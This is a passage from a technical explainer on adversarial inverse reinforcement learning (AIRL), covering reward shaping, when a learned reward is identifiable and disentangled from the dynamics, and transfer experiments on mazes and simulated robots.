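f(s,a) = log π_E(a|s) + log(demonstrator's visits to s / learner's visits to s)

where π_E is the demonstrator's policy and both kinds of visits are relative frequencies. The second term is the correction for state visits that lowered f above the laptop. They prove that if a new policy scores higher than the old one on f plus entropy, it is also closer to the demonstrator, as measured by the reverse Kullback–Leibler divergence. This holds however much the policy has changed. Repeating the two updates therefore brings the learner steadily closer, and the procedure converges to a stationary point of that divergence, which need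 not be a perfect match.

Ordinary adversarial imitation has a weaker guarantee, because its reward is valid only near the policy that the classifier trained on. In the two-action example, the signal at the start is +0.47 for swinging left and −0.92 for carrying straight on. A learner that fully maximised these as fixed rewards would always swing left. The next classifier would give a very large reward for carrying straight on, and the learner would alternate between the two actions. If the learner instead maximises f plus entropy, with the entropy updated as the policy changes, the best policy is exp f. This policy swings left with probability 0.8 and carries straight on with probability 0.2, which matches the demonstrators after one update.

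The training loop above computes the reward signal once per round and holds it fixed until the next. For small updates this makes no difference. A small change in the policy alters its average of −log π mainly by changing how often it takes each action. The change in the logarithms has almost no effect on the average, because the probabilities must still add up to 1. A small update therefore goes in the same direction whether the reward is fixed or changing, and a method that limits the size of each update keeps it small enough for this to hold.

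The weak point of this argument is its assumption of a perfect classifier. A real classifier has to estimate, from a limited number of demonstrations, how likely a step is under the demonstrator compared with the learner. Arenz and Neumann note that this is hard in problems with many dimensions, especially in regions that the demonstrator or the learner does not visit.

### What f converges to

If training succeeds, the learner visits the same states as the demonstrator and the correction for state visits vanishes. D is then 0.5 everywhere, so exp f(s,a) equals π_E(a|s), and

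f(s,a) = log π_E(a|s) = A(s,a)

where A is the demonstrator's advantage. The second equality is the property of the maximum-causal-entropy model that the advantage of an action equals the log of its probability. In the example, −0.22 and −1.61 are the advantages of the two actions. Kang spells out what this result takes for granted. The policy must have reached the demonstrator's, and the network must be flexible enough to represent the best classifier. If either fails, f reflects the current stage of the contest between the two networks.

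The advantage is a valid reward in that a policy trained on it in the same environment behaves like the demonstrator, but it contains no more information than the demonstrator's policy. As Kang points out, economists had a method in 1993 for extracting the same quantity directly from the frequencies of people's choices, and anyone with a converged GAIL policy could get it by taking the logarithm of the policy's probabilities. The advantage also doesn't separate the value of the present state from that of future ones. It is −1.61 for carrying straight on, which could be because that state is bad in itself or because a worse state follows. Fu and colleagues call such a reward heavily *entangled* with the dynamics, since the reward for each action depends on what was best in the training environment. If the laptop moves, a learner trained on this f may still swing left at the old place.

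### Splitting f into a reward and a shaping term

To separate the two, Fu and colleagues build f out of two networks, g and h:

f(s, a, s') = g(s) + γh(s') − h(s)

Here s' is the next state. The network g is meant to hold the reward, and h is meant to hold everything else. The classifier now takes s' as an input too, but its formula and the training loop stay the same. Logistic regression trains g and h together, and afterwards the user keeps only g.

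The form of the h terms comes from a result that Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999. Potential shaping adds γΦ(s') − Φ(s) to a reward, where Φ is any function of the state, and leaves the optimal policy unchanged. Without discounting, for example, a trajectory through states where Φ is 0, 2 and 5 gets added rewards of 2 − 0 and 5 − 2, which sum to 5. A trajectory through states where Φ is 0, −4 and 5 gets −4 and then 9, which also sum to 5. The total depends only on the first and last states, so shaping gives no reason to prefer one route between them over another. Demonstrations show only behaviour, so they fit a reward and its shaped versions equally well. The h terms can represent the shaping separately, so that it need not end up in g.

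The choice also fits the quantity that f should converge to. If the true reward r depends only on the state and the dynamics are deterministic, the Q-value of an action is r(s) + γV(s'), where V is the value of a state. The advantage is therefore

A(s,a) = r(s) + γV(s') − V(s)

This has the same form as f, with r in place of g and V in place of h. Under further conditions on the dynamics, a perfectly trained g equals the true reward up to a constant.

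More basically, the h terms are needed because a function of the current state alone gives every action the same score. With f = g(s), the classifier could not represent a preference for swinging left. Now suppose the two actions lead to different states. Their scores must still differ by log 0.8 − log 0.2 = 1.39. Since g(s) and h(s) are the same for both actions, the difference has to come from γh(s'). With γ = 0.99, h must be 1.40 higher in the state to the left than in the state straight ahead. The higher h reflects the better prospects of the state on the left, so h acts as a value function.

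Fu and colleagues write the general form with g(s,a), and for plain imitation they let g depend on the action. But then training need not split the advantage between g and h, because g can equal all of it while h is zero. In the experiments where a new policy had to learn from the reward in a changed environment, they compared this version with a state-only g.

The formula fits less well when the dynamics are random. If the cup sometimes slips, the same action leads to different next states, so f varies between attempts while the advantage stays the same. Fu and colleagues treat f in that case as a single-sample estimate of the advantage. Kang objects that the classifier may then be unable to output 0.5 everywhere, even in principle.

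For the simulated robots, g was a linear function of its inputs, while h, the shaping term, was a network with two layers of 32 units. So the learned reward was a weighted sum, much as in Abbeel and Ng's method, and the flexible part of the model was h. This worked without hand-written features partly because the simulator's inputs were already compact measurements. With camera images as input, g would also need to be a deep network, and the classifier could more easily succeed by memorising the demonstrations.

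### Keeping the training stable

AIRL shares the known problems of adversarial training. Kang lists three: the alternating updates may never converge, the policy may collapse onto a narrow set of behaviours, or the two networks may converge to a suboptimal point. Users therefore add several measures that are not part of the derivation.

**Old samples as negatives.** The classifier in the basic loop sees only the current policy's steps as negative examples. Early in training, the arm may often knock into the laptop, and f becomes low in those states. Once the policy learns to avoid the laptop, the negative examples no longer include collisions, and nothing keeps f low there as the network keeps changing. Fu and colleagues write that the reward can "forget" the signal it gave to an earlier policy. This doesn't harm the current policy, which no longer visits those states, but a new policy trained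 from scratch on the final reward starts out clumsy and will visit them.

To reduce this, Fu and colleagues mixed in policy samples from the previous 20 iterations as negatives, which they say helps only partly. This also departs from the derivation, which assumes that all the negatives come from the current policy. Suppose the policy already matches the demonstrators at 0.8 and 0.2, but the negatives average 0.65 and 0.35 because they include older behaviour. If the formula for D uses the current policy's probabilities, the best classifier has log-odds of +0.21 and −0.56 instead of zero. The two values of f then differ by 2.15 instead of 1.39, so f exaggerates the preference for swinging left. The error disappears if the policy stops changing for long enough that all 20 iterations are alike.

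Since the gradient argument assumes an optimal policy for the current f, it seems natural to update the policy several times before the next classifier update changes f. The loop that Fu and colleagues describe doesn't specify how many policy updates to make per classifier update. Guided cost learning had already worked with a small policy improvement per round. Arenz and Neumann's guarantee supports making larger improvements, since it allows policy updates of any size.

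Arenz and Neumann tested this with a related method of their own, which learns from a fixed set of demonstrations without acting in the environment. On a simulated running robot, it worked best with 10,000 policy updates and 1,000 Q-function updates per round, while ValueDice, a comparable adversarial method, worked best with 1 and 5. The new method also imitated better, although they say the comparison was not meant to show a practical advantage. Unlike this method, AIRL itself usually needs new steps in the environment for each extra policy update.

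Training the classifier too thoroughly can also cause problems. If the demonstrators never take some action in a state, the best value of f for that action is minus infinity, so a classifier trained for a long time on few demonstrations can produce extremely large penalties. Arenz and Neumann also note that adversarial training usually updates the discriminator only slightly in each round, because a nearly perfect discriminator gives the generator almost no gradient.

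**Reward normalisation.** Reinforcement learning algorithms are often sensitive to the size of the reward, and the size of AIRL's signal, f − log π, changes throughout training. Implementations commonly divide the signal by a running estimate of its standard deviation. Dividing the whole signal by a constant does not change which policy is best, but rescaling only f does, because it changes the balance between f and entropy. In the two-action example, doubling f would change the best policy's probabilities from 0.8 and 0.2 to 0.94 and 0.06. Changing the weight on entropy has a similar effect. The derivation uses a weight of 1, but Fu and colleagues set it to 0.1 for the simulated robots and to 1 only for a simple task of moving a point through a maze.

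**Episode endings.** Some implementations also subtract the signal's average, which adds the same constant to every step. This is harmless if all episodes have the same length. If an episode can end early, for example when a robot falls over, the constant changes how much the robot gains by staying upright. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* describes this as a common error in implementations, which implicitly give zero reward after an episode ends. The learner then tries to prolong the episode if the reward is always positive, and to end it if the reward is always negative.

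The effect can be large enough to be mistaken for learning. Kostrikov and colleagues found that a simulated hopping robot behaved fairly competently when it received the same positive reward at every step until it fell. AIRL's f can cause the opposite error. When the actions are discrete, the learned f is the logarithm of a probability, which is never positive, so an agent trained on f without the entropy bonus can gain by finishing early. One remedy is to learn a separate reward for the state after the episode ends, but AIRL's classifier never receives that state as input. The *Primer* recommends comparing algorithms in environments where every episode has the same length.

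## When is the learned function the demonstrator's reward?

AIRL splits f into a reward network g and a shaping network h, in the hope that g will match the demonstrator's reward. Whether it does depends first on how many different rewards would lead to the same demonstrations, because even a perfectly trained classifier cannot distinguish between rewards that fit the demonstrations equally well.

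### What shaping leaves unchanged

In *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) proved that potential shaping, which adds γΦ(s') − Φ(s) to the reward, keeps the same optimal policies under all dynamics, provided that Φ is zero wherever the task ends. They also proved that, without more knowledge of the environment, any other transformation may change the optimal policy, except multiplying the reward by a positive constant.

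The 1999 theorem is about agents that maximise reward alone. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (Adamczyk, Arriojas and colleagues, 2022) extended it to agents that also receive an entropy bonus, like the demonstrator that AIRL assumes. Multiplying the reward by a constant does change these agents' behaviour, because it alters the balance between reward and entropy.

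Shaping is harmless as long as the environment stays the same. Fu and colleagues use an environment with three states, S, A and B, to show what can happen when it changes. In S, action a leads to A and action b leads to B. In A and B the only action leads back to S. The true reward is +1 for being in A, −1 for being in B and 0 for being in S. Taking Φ to be 0 in S, 1 in A and −1 in B, and ignoring discounting, moves these rewards onto the actions that lead there:

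| Step | True reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|
| Action a, from S to A | 0 | +1 |
| Action b, from S to B | 0 | −1 |
| Return from A to S | +1 | 0 |
| Return from B to S | −1 | 0 |

A round trip through A earns 1 under both rewards, and a round trip through B earns −1. The difference is 2, so a demonstrator who follows the maximum-entropy model takes action a 88% of the time under either reward. An observer therefore could not tell the two rewards apart from any number of demonstrations.

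Now suppose that action a leads to B and action b leads to A. An agent with the true reward would switch to b. The shaped reward still gives +1 for a, so a learner trained on it takes action a, and so reaches B, 88% of the time. Its average true reward per round trip falls from +0.76 to −0.76.

### Disentangled rewards

Fu and colleagues call a learned reward *disentangled*, with respect to a true reward and a set of dynamics, if both rewards yield the same optimal policy under every dynamics in the set. The shaped reward in the table is not disentangled for any set that includes both the original environment and the swapped one. Fu and colleagues prove two theorems for true rewards that depend only on the state.

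According to one of them, a reward that is disentangled for all dynamics must itself be state-only. It cannot depend on the action because, if the next state is the same whatever the agent does, all actions are equally good under the true reward, and the demonstrator chooses evenly among them. If the learned reward scored one action higher, the learner would choose that action more often.

As worded, the theorem also applies to rewards that depend on the next state, where its claim is too strong. The reward r(s) + γΦ(s') − Φ(s) depends on the next state, but Ng and colleagues' result implies that it is disentangled for all dynamics. In the example, this reward gives +1 for arriving in A by any action, so it still works after the swap. The reward fails after the swap only when the +1 is attached to the action.

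The other theorem gives a sufficient condition. If the learned reward is state-only and explains the demonstrator's behaviour in one *decomposable* environment, it is disentangled for all dynamics. The three-state example shows how this can fail when the environment is not decomposable. Suppose the learned reward is 1 in S, 0 in A and −2 in B. This reward is state-only, and the round trips still earn 1 and −1, so the behaviour is the same as before. But if the agent can now also stay where it is, then under the true reward it should go to A and stay there, earning 1 per step. Under the learned reward it should stay in S, where its true reward is 0.

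Fu and colleagues call two states linked if some state can reach both in one step, or if both are linked to a third state. The dynamics are decomposable if all states are linked. In the example, S can reach A and B in one step, so A and B are linked. No state can reach both S and either of the other two in one step, so S is linked to neither. If the agent can stay in S, then S can reach all three states, and the dynamics become decomposable.

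*A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* gives a less obvious example of failure, a grid where every move goes to a neighbouring cell. If we colour the cells like a chessboard, every move from a white cell leads to a black one and vice versa, so white cells never link to black ones. Adding an action that leaves the agent in place again solves the problem.

It is less clear whether robots meet the condition. Fu and colleagues write that all the environments in their experiments do, while the *Primer* could not determine this for standard simulated robots or for Atari games. A cart with position x and speed v gives some reason for doubt. Its next position is x + v, and a push changes only its speed. All the states that can follow a given state then have the same position, so states with different positions never link. With γ = 0.99, a bonus of 0.99v − 0.01x depends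 only on the current state, but it is also pure shaping, with the position as the potential. A learned reward could therefore include this bonus without affecting the cart's behaviour. If the wheels later slip, so that the next position is no longer x + v, the bonus does affect behaviour. Simulated robots are more complicated than this cart, so the example doesn't settle the question for them.

### Why g can equal the reward

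Fu and colleagues prove that AIRL recovers the reward under the following assumptions. The true reward is state-only, the dynamics are deterministic and decomposable, g is a function of the state alone, and training has reached the point where f equals the demonstrator's advantage on every possible step. Then, for every state s and every state s' that can follow it,

g(s) + γh(s') − h(s) = r(s) + γV(s') − V(s)

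Let δ = g − r be the error in the reward network and Δ = h − V the error in the shaping network. Moving everything to one side and rearranging gives

δ(s) − Δ(s) = −γΔ(s')

The left-hand side depends only on s, so Δ must have the same value in all the states that can follow s. This makes Δ equal in any two linked states, and decomposability links them all. So Δ is a constant c, and the equation reduces to δ(s) = (1 − γ)c. Therefore

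h(s) = V(s) + c

g(s) = r(s) + (1 − γ)c

For example, if γ = 0.99 and the shaping network's output is 10 too high everywhere, the learned reward is 0.1 too high everywhere. This constant affects behaviour only if episodes can differ in length.

In the three-state example without the option to stay, the argument shows only that Δ(A) = Δ(B). If Δ(S) is 1 higher, the error in g is +1 in S and −1 in both A and B, which gives the misleading reward of 1, 0 and −2.

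Fu and colleagues also checked the result on small random environments with 16 states and 4 actions, where the true reward was 1 for any action in one state and 0 elsewhere. AIRL with a state-only g recovered this reward. When g could also depend on the action, AIRL recovered a shaped advantage instead, although the training environment and the demonstrator were the same.

### Where the assumptions fail

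Kang shows that dropping any one of the assumptions brings the ambiguity back. Some of these assumptions are likely to fail in practice.

**Rewards that depend on actions.** People often care about effort, which depends on what they do rather than where they are. Suppose action a in the three-state example has a penalty of 0.5. Going to A is now better than going to B by only 1.5. A state-only g cannot represent the penalty separately, but it can fit the behaviour by giving A a reward of 0.5 and B a reward of −1. This matches the demonstrations exactly but undervalues A, which matters if the agent later finds a way to stay there. If two actions with different penalties lead to the same state, a state-only g cannot fit the demonstrator's preference between them.

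Letting g depend on the action does not help. Kang points out that for any function h, setting g(s,a) = log π_E(a|s) − γh(s') + h(s), where π_E is the demonstrator's policy, still makes f equal the advantage exactly.

When an action can lead to several states, the demonstrations constrain only the average potential of those states. Suppose that in state S one action leads to A or B with equal chance, a second leads to C, and a third stays in S, while A, B and C all lead back to S. All four states are linked, because S can reach each of them. But adding 1 to the reward of A and subtracting 1 from the reward of B doesn't change the demonstrator's choices, because the average over A and B stays the same. A demonstrator who is indifferent between the first two actions may like A, B and C equally, or may like A more than C and B less.

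In an even simpler case, each state has one action, which can lead to any state. All states are again linked, but the demonstrator never makes a choice, so the behaviour carries no information about the reward. Fu and colleagues state their theorem about state-only rewards for general dynamics, but their proof relies on equal average potentials implying equal potentials. That step is valid for deterministic dynamics, and the *Primer* restricts its version of the theorem to that case.

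For random dynamics, Kang instead requires that if a potential has the same average over next states for every action in each state, it must be constant. Many environments with enough varied actions meet this condition. In the 16-state experiment, comparing the four actions gives three equations per state, or 48 in all, for the 16 unknown values of the potential. When the transition matrices are drawn at random, a non-constant potential is very unlikely to satisfy all 48 equations.

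Random dynamics can also keep f from equalling the advantage. A 2024 variant by Zhan, Wu and colleagues therefore replaces h(s') with its average under a learned model of the dynamics. Kang notes that this lets the formula match the advantage, but the condition on average potentials is still necessary.

The maximum-entropy demonstrator takes every action with some probability, so unlimited demonstrations would eventually cover everything that is reachable. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023) prove in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* that this kind of data does not constrain the rewards of unreachable steps at all. With a few dozen demonstrations, many reachable steps are missing too. Fifty demonstrations will almost certainly not show people carrying the cup over the laptop, whether they do so once in 10,000 trips or once in a million.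 But the logarithms of these probabilities are −9.2 and −13.8, which imply quite different rewards.

Even unlimited data from a demonstrator who always acts optimally leave much of the reward undetermined. Skalse and colleagues show that the reward in unvisited states can then be almost anything, as long as it doesn't make leaving the demonstrated path worthwhile. In the three-state example, an optimal demonstrator always goes to A, and would do the same if A were worth 100. If the demonstrator instead chooses A 88% of the time, we can infer how much better A is, but only by assuming that mistakes follow the Boltzmann formula, and real people may not make mistakes that way.

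### Does a rank condition help?

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, propose replacing decomposability with a rank condition. Let P be the matrix of state-to-state transition probabilities under the demonstrator's policy, I the identity matrix, and |S| the number of states. They argue that AIRL can recover a disentangled reward if P − I has rank |S| − 1. They expect this to hold for most real environments, although nobody can test it when the dynamics are unknown.

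Their argument starts, like that of Fu and colleagues, from a learned state-only reward that equals the true one plus an error b(s). To leave the behaviour unchanged, the error must satisfy

b(s) = γ × (average of φ(s') after action a) − φ(s)

for some potential φ and *for every action a*. Zhang and colleagues average this over the demonstrator's actions, which gives b = (γP − I)φ in matrix form. They then set the right-hand side to zero and look at the solutions. If the rank is |S| − 1, the solutions have one free parameter, and as γ approaches 1 they approach constant potentials. From this they conclude that φ and b are constant.

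For any γ below 1, however, γP − I has rank |S|, not |S| − 1. If (γP − I)φ = 0, then φ in each state is γ times an average of φ over the next states. In the state where φ is largest in absolute value, this is possible only if φ is zero, so φ is zero everywhere and the matrix is invertible. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proves this differently, from the one-to-one correspondence between state-only rewards and value functions. The proposed argument therefore concerns only the limit where γ goes to 1.

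A more serious problem remains even in the limit. Setting the right-hand side to zero finds potentials that add nothing to the reward, but the question was which potentials change the reward without changing the behaviour. In the three-state example, with two actions in S and one each in A and B, P − I has rank 2 as long as the demonstrator follows the maximum-entropy model, so the condition holds. But the rewards 0, 1, −1 and 1, 0, −2 for S, A and B produce the same behaviour and do not differ by a constant.

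Zhang and colleagues also give an environment that is decomposable but fails their condition. A middle state leads to itself and to two other states with probability 1/3 each, and those two lead only to themselves. Zhang and colleagues conclude that AIRL cannot recover the reward there, but P does not contain enough information to decide this, because averaging over actions gives the same P in two different cases. If the middle state has three actions, each leading with certainty to a different state, then the potential must be equal in all three states and the reward is recoverable up to a constant. If it has a single action with a random result, the demonstrator has no choices to make and the behaviour reveals nothing about the reward.

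The same paper argues that AIRL cannot disentangle the reward if the policy is trained with soft actor-critic, a reinforcement learning algorithm with an entropy bonus. In its derivation, the learned reward contains an extra term that depends on the policy. This term appears because the learner has an entropy bonus and the demonstrator doesn't. In Fu and colleagues' proof both have the bonus, and the term cancels. So the result concerns a mismatch between the demonstrator and the learner's model of it, and doesn't show that an entropy bonus prevents disentangling in general.

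### How much a single policy leaves open

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, describe all the rewards that fit a given maximum-entropy policy when the dynamics are known. One can choose any function v of the state, and there is then exactly one reward for which the policy is optimal and v is the value function:

r(s,a) = log π_E(a|s) + v(s) − γ × (average of v(s') after action a)

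This assumes an entropy weight of 1. The behaviour therefore doesn't determine the value function at all. Counting the unknowns gives the same result. In an environment with 100 states and 5 actions, a reward has 500 values. A policy has only four independent probabilities per state, or 400 in total, so 100 values remain free. Restricting the reward to functions of the state reduces the unknowns to 100, and this restriction makes AIRL's result possible. Cao and colleagues assume finitely many states and actions, but Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, extend identifiability results of this kind to continuous states and actions.

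Skalse and colleagues determine exactly which rewards remain possible given each of several kinds of data, when the reward may depend on the state, the action and the next state. They assume unlimited data from a person who behaves exactly as the model describes.

| Data | Changes to the reward that the data cannot detect |
|---|---|
| Demonstrations from a Boltzmann-rational or maximum-entropy person | Potential shaping; moving reward among the possible results of an action while keeping its average; any change to unreachable steps |
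| Demonstrations from an optimal person | Any change that keeps the same actions optimal in the states the person visits |
| Noisy comparisons of whole trajectories | Shaping with an equal potential in all starting states; any change to unreachable steps |
| Noisy comparisons of short pieces of trajectories | Any change to impossible steps |

Comparisons of short pieces of behavior do best because a person can compare single steps without considering the value of everything that follows. As with demonstrations, the size of the differences is inferred from the noise in the person's choices. If the Boltzmann formula is right, someone who prefers one piece 73% of the time values it 1 higher.

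Moving reward among an action's possible results leaves the average the same. Steps that are impossible in training have no effect on that average, so their rewards can be anything. In the three-state example, the step from S to B by action a never happens in training. A reward of +100 for it would fit the demonstrations, but after the swap it would send the learner to B every time. Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that wherever the new dynamics differ from the old, one can choose any expected value and find a reward that has it and fits the data perfectly. They conclude that demonstrations from one environment cannot guarantee transfer to another. This is consistent with Fu and colleagues' guarantee, which comes from restricting the reward to depend only on the state, so that it cannot treat the same state differently depending on how the agent got there. Their guarantee therefore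 depends on the assumption that the person's true reward is state-only.

### What identifies the reward more fully

**The same person in two environments.** Cao and colleagues prove that demonstrations under two different dynamics, or with two different discount factors, can identify a reward up to a constant even if it depends on the action. In the example, let x be the reward for action a minus the reward for action b, and let y be the reward for being in A minus the reward for being in B. The log odds of choosing a over b are x + y in the original environment and x − y after the swap. The true reward gives 2 and −2, so x = 0 and y = 2. The shaped reward would give 2 in both environments.

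Changing the discount factor also separates x from y, because y comes one step later. With γ = 0.9 the log-odds are x + 0.9y = 1.8, and with γ = 0.5 they are x + 0.5y = 1.0. A less patient demonstrator picks A 73% of the time instead of 86%, and this drop shows that the reward comes after the action rather than with it.

The two environments must differ in enough ways. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives a test in which a matrix that combines the two sets of dynamics must have rank 2|S| − 1. The three-state example fails because it needs rank 5 and its matrix has only four rows, one for each available action in each state. The swap reveals x and y but not how S compares with A and B. With 16 states and 4 actions, the matrix has 64 rows and needs rank 31, so two environments that differ at random would almost certainly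 be enough.

Cao and colleagues warn that the answer can also be very sensitive to errors. If the two discount factors were 0.9 and 0.89, the log-odds would be 1.80 and 1.78. An error of 0.02 in one of the log-odds, about a quarter of a percentage point in the probability of choosing a, would change the estimate of y from 2 to 0 or 4.

A single environment can also be enough if the person acts under a known deadline and their reward does not change over time. Suppose staying in S is possible and nothing has any value after the deadline. On the last step, the choices in S show only how the immediate rewards of the three actions compare. One step earlier, the choices also depend on the rewards of A and B, so the learner can subtract the part it already knows to compare those rewards. Cao and colleagues prove that for deterministic dynamics this works whenever the person can stay in the starting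 state, can reach every other state, and has at least one more step than it takes to reach the farthest state. Without the option to stay, the agent in the three-state example alternates between S and the other two states, and a deadline doesn't reveal how S compares with them. The learner also needs to observe many attempts, since each one shows only one choice at each time step.

Economists usually assume instead that every state has an *anchor action* whose reward is known. In a classic study of when to replace bus engines, the anchor is replacing the engine, because the model specifies its cost in advance. Kang shows that this assumption identifies the whole reward, including its dependence on actions, even when the dynamics are random, as long as they are known.

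The method is easiest to understand when the anchor is stopping, which has zero reward and nothing afterwards, so its Q-value is 0. Since the log-probability of an action is its Q-value minus the value of the state, the value of the state is the negative logarithm of the probability of stopping. If people stop 10% of the time in a state, its value is 2.3, and if they stop 1% of the time, its value is 4.6. Given the value of every state, the formula of Cao and colleagues gives the reward for every action.

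Kang calls the anchor a normalisation rather than a restriction because it does not limit which behaviour the model can express. But if the person's reward for stopping is actually negative and varies from state to state, the learned function is a shaped version of their reward. It would reproduce their behaviour in the original environment but could produce the wrong behaviour in a new one, like the shaped reward in the three-state example.

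## Does the learned reward train good behaviour in a changed environment?

The proof that AIRL recovers the reward rests on assumptions that real training runs don't meet exactly, so researchers need experiments to test how well the result holds in practice. In the usual experiment, called a transfer test, they learn a reward in one environment, change its dynamics, and train a new policy on the learned reward. In a simulator they can score the new policy exactly, because they wrote the true reward and hid it from the learner.

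### The original transfer tests

Fu and colleagues tested the learned rewards on the 16-state problems where state-only AIRL had recovered the true reward. They drew new transition probabilities and computed the best policy for each learned reward. The state-only reward led to optimal behaviour. The state-action reward, a shaped advantage, led to a policy only slightly better than choosing actions at random.

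Fu and colleagues also ran two larger experiments. In one, a point moves through a small maze to a goal, and a wall forces it to go round on the left during training and on the right during the test. In the other, a simulated four-legged robot called the "ant" learns to run forwards, and for the test they shrank and disabled its two front legs. The table gives average scores in the changed environments over five runs, where higher is better.

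| What the new environment receives | Maze | Ant |
|---|---|---|
| True reward | −8.45 | 315.5 |
| AIRL reward, state-only | −8.82 | 130.3 |
| AIRL reward, state-action | −31.2 | −41.4 |
| Reward from whole-trajectory classifier, state-only | −41.8 | −43.4 |
| Reward from whole-trajectory classifier, state-action | −40.2 | −44.8 |
| Policy copied with GAIL | −29.9 | −58.8 |

In the maze, the state-only reward trained the point almost as well as the true reward did. The state-action reward made the point head for its old route, which the wall now blocked. The ant trained on the state-only reward scored 41% as high as one trained on the true reward, and every alternative scored below zero. The ant trained on the state-only reward turned its body and crawled on its two hind legs, a gait absent from the demonstrations, so in this case the learned reward clearly captured more than the old behaviour.

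The GAIL row is not directly comparable with the others, because Fu and colleagues moved GAIL's trained policy to the new environment instead of training a new one on its discriminator. The whole-trajectory rows also provide little evidence about state-only rewards, since the whole-trajectory method had already failed to imitate the undamaged ant.

When the environment didn't change, AIRL performed about as well as GAIL. Given 50 demonstrations, AIRL with a state-action reward scored 1,238.6 on the ant and 1,839.8 on Half-Cheetah, a simulated two-legged runner. GAIL scored 1,358.7 and 1,642.8, and the demonstrator scored 1,537.9 and 1,811.2. But state-only AIRL, the version that transfers, scored only 891.9 on Half-Cheetah. *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (McKinney, Krueger and colleagues, 2023) describes the true reward for this robot as forward speed minus a penalty for large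 actions, which a state-only reward can't represent directly. This may be one reason for the drop. The ant's state-only score fell much less, to 1,089.3, so the effect of the restriction seems to vary a lot between tasks.

### What a linear reward can express

In the maze and robot tasks, g, the part of the model that users keep for transfer, was only a weighted sum of the simulator's measurements.

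A reward that is a weighted sum of the state variables suits a running robot. The robot's forward speed is roughly one number in the simulator's state, so a good reward needs little more than a large weight on that number. Such a reward would not suit the cup and the laptop. There, people wanted roughly a penalty that grows as the cup comes within 0.3 metres of the laptop and is zero everywhere else. A weighted sum of the cup's coordinates can only make one direction better than another, so if moving left near the laptop raised the reward, continuing left would keep raising it at the same rate to the far end of the room. Someone would have to add the distance to the laptop, with its cut-off, as an input, which is a hand-written feature.

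The transfer results don't fully support the claim that the method needs no hand-written features, because the task's reward was already close to linear in the measurements the simulator supplied. A deep network for g could express more rewards, but it could also fit many more wrong ones, and the successes with a linear g don't show how often that would happen.

### The same maze, tested again

Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, returned to the maze task and learned rewards in four ways: by AIRL with a state-only reward, by AIRL with a state-action reward, by regression on labels of the true reward, and from comparisons between trajectories. They then froze each reward and used it to train new policies from scratch, both in the original maze and in the one with the moved wall. Training a new policy in the original maze is called *retraining*.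 It is a stricter test than scoring the policy that AIRL trains while it learns the reward, because that policy learned from a reward that kept changing in response to its mistakes.

| Reward | AIRL's own policy | New policy, same maze | New policy, moved wall | Distance from true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | – | −5.19 | −6.59 | 0.00 |
| Regression | – | −5.47 | −6.30 | 0.03 |
| Comparisons | – | −5.57 | −5.04 | 0.06 |
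| AIRL, state-only | −5.43 | −27.3 | −22.7 | 0.40 |
| AIRL, state-action | −5.05 | −30.7 | −29.0 | 0.89 |

The policies that AIRL trained while learning the rewards were as good as a policy trained on the true reward. New policies trained on the finished rewards did very badly, even though the maze was the same, so the moved wall can't be the cause. A weak training algorithm can't be the cause either, since the same algorithm did well with the other three rewards. The scores are averages over nine runs. It isn't clear why the state-only reward did so much worse here than in the experiments of Fu and colleagues.

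### Measuring the distance between two rewards

The last column of the table is a measure that Gleave and colleagues call EPIC, short for Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison. It compares two rewards directly, without training a policy. Simply subtracting one from the other would not work, because rewards that differ by potential shaping or by a positive scale factor lead to the same behaviour. EPIC removes the shaping first, by converting each reward R into a standard form:

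C(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + average of [γR(s',A,S') − R(s,A,S') − γR(S,A,S')]

Capital S, A and S' stand for states and actions drawn at random from a fixed distribution. If we add a potential Φ to R, every term containing Φ cancels.

The three-state example shows this with γ = 1. The true reward gives +1 for being in A and −1 for being in B, and its shaped version gives the same amounts for arriving in them. In standard form, with states drawn uniformly, both rewards become +1 for arriving in A, −1 for arriving in B and 0 for arriving in S.

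EPIC then computes the correlation ρ between the two standard forms over a chosen collection of steps and defines the distance as √((1 − ρ)/2). The distance is 0 for perfectly correlated rewards, 0.71 for uncorrelated ones and 1 for exact opposites. AIRL's state-action reward had a distance of 0.89, so on these steps it was negatively correlated with the true reward.

The distance depends heavily on which steps are used to measure it. Suppose the learned reward gives +1 for taking action a, wherever it leads, and −1 for taking action b. On steps from the original environment, where a always leads to A, the learned reward correlates perfectly with the true reward, and the distance is 0. If the steps also include equally many on which a leads to B and b leads to A, the correlation is 0 and the distance is 0.71. A learned reward can therefore have a small distance on training steps and still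 fail in a changed environment.

Gleave and colleagues built a reward, "Mirage", to demonstrate the same weakness. It equals the true reward except at one spot on the far side of the wall, where it is higher than at the goal. Its distance from the true reward was 0.017 on steps from a random policy and almost zero on steps from an expert, since neither policy goes near the spot. New policies trained on Mirage scored about −30. On a mixture of random and expert steps, which reached the spot more often, the distance rose to 0.40, about the same as for state-only AIRL.

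They also proved that a small distance limits how much true reward a policy can lose by optimising the wrong reward function, even under new dynamics. With γ = 0.99, the limit is at least 1,600 times the typical size of the reward, multiplied by the distance, which is too loose to guarantee much at AIRL's distances. Computing the distance also requires the true reward, which people who need to learn a reward don't have.

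### Is the reward at fault, or the training?

By 2024, poor transfer was a common complaint about AIRL. Zhang and colleagues list three papers from 2020 to 2022 that reported it even after replacing the original policy optimiser with soft actor-critic (SAC), an off-policy algorithm that reuses steps taken by earlier policies and so usually needs fewer new ones. Zhang and colleagues argue that these papers used the wrong algorithm at one of the two stages. They recommend learning the reward with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which uses only steps from the current policy, and then training the new policy with SAC.

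They tested this on five pairs of environments, with five runs each:

- the original maze test, with the wall moved to the other side
- two pairs that end in a more complicated maze with several walls
- the ant with disabled front legs
- an ant whose legs are twice as long as in training

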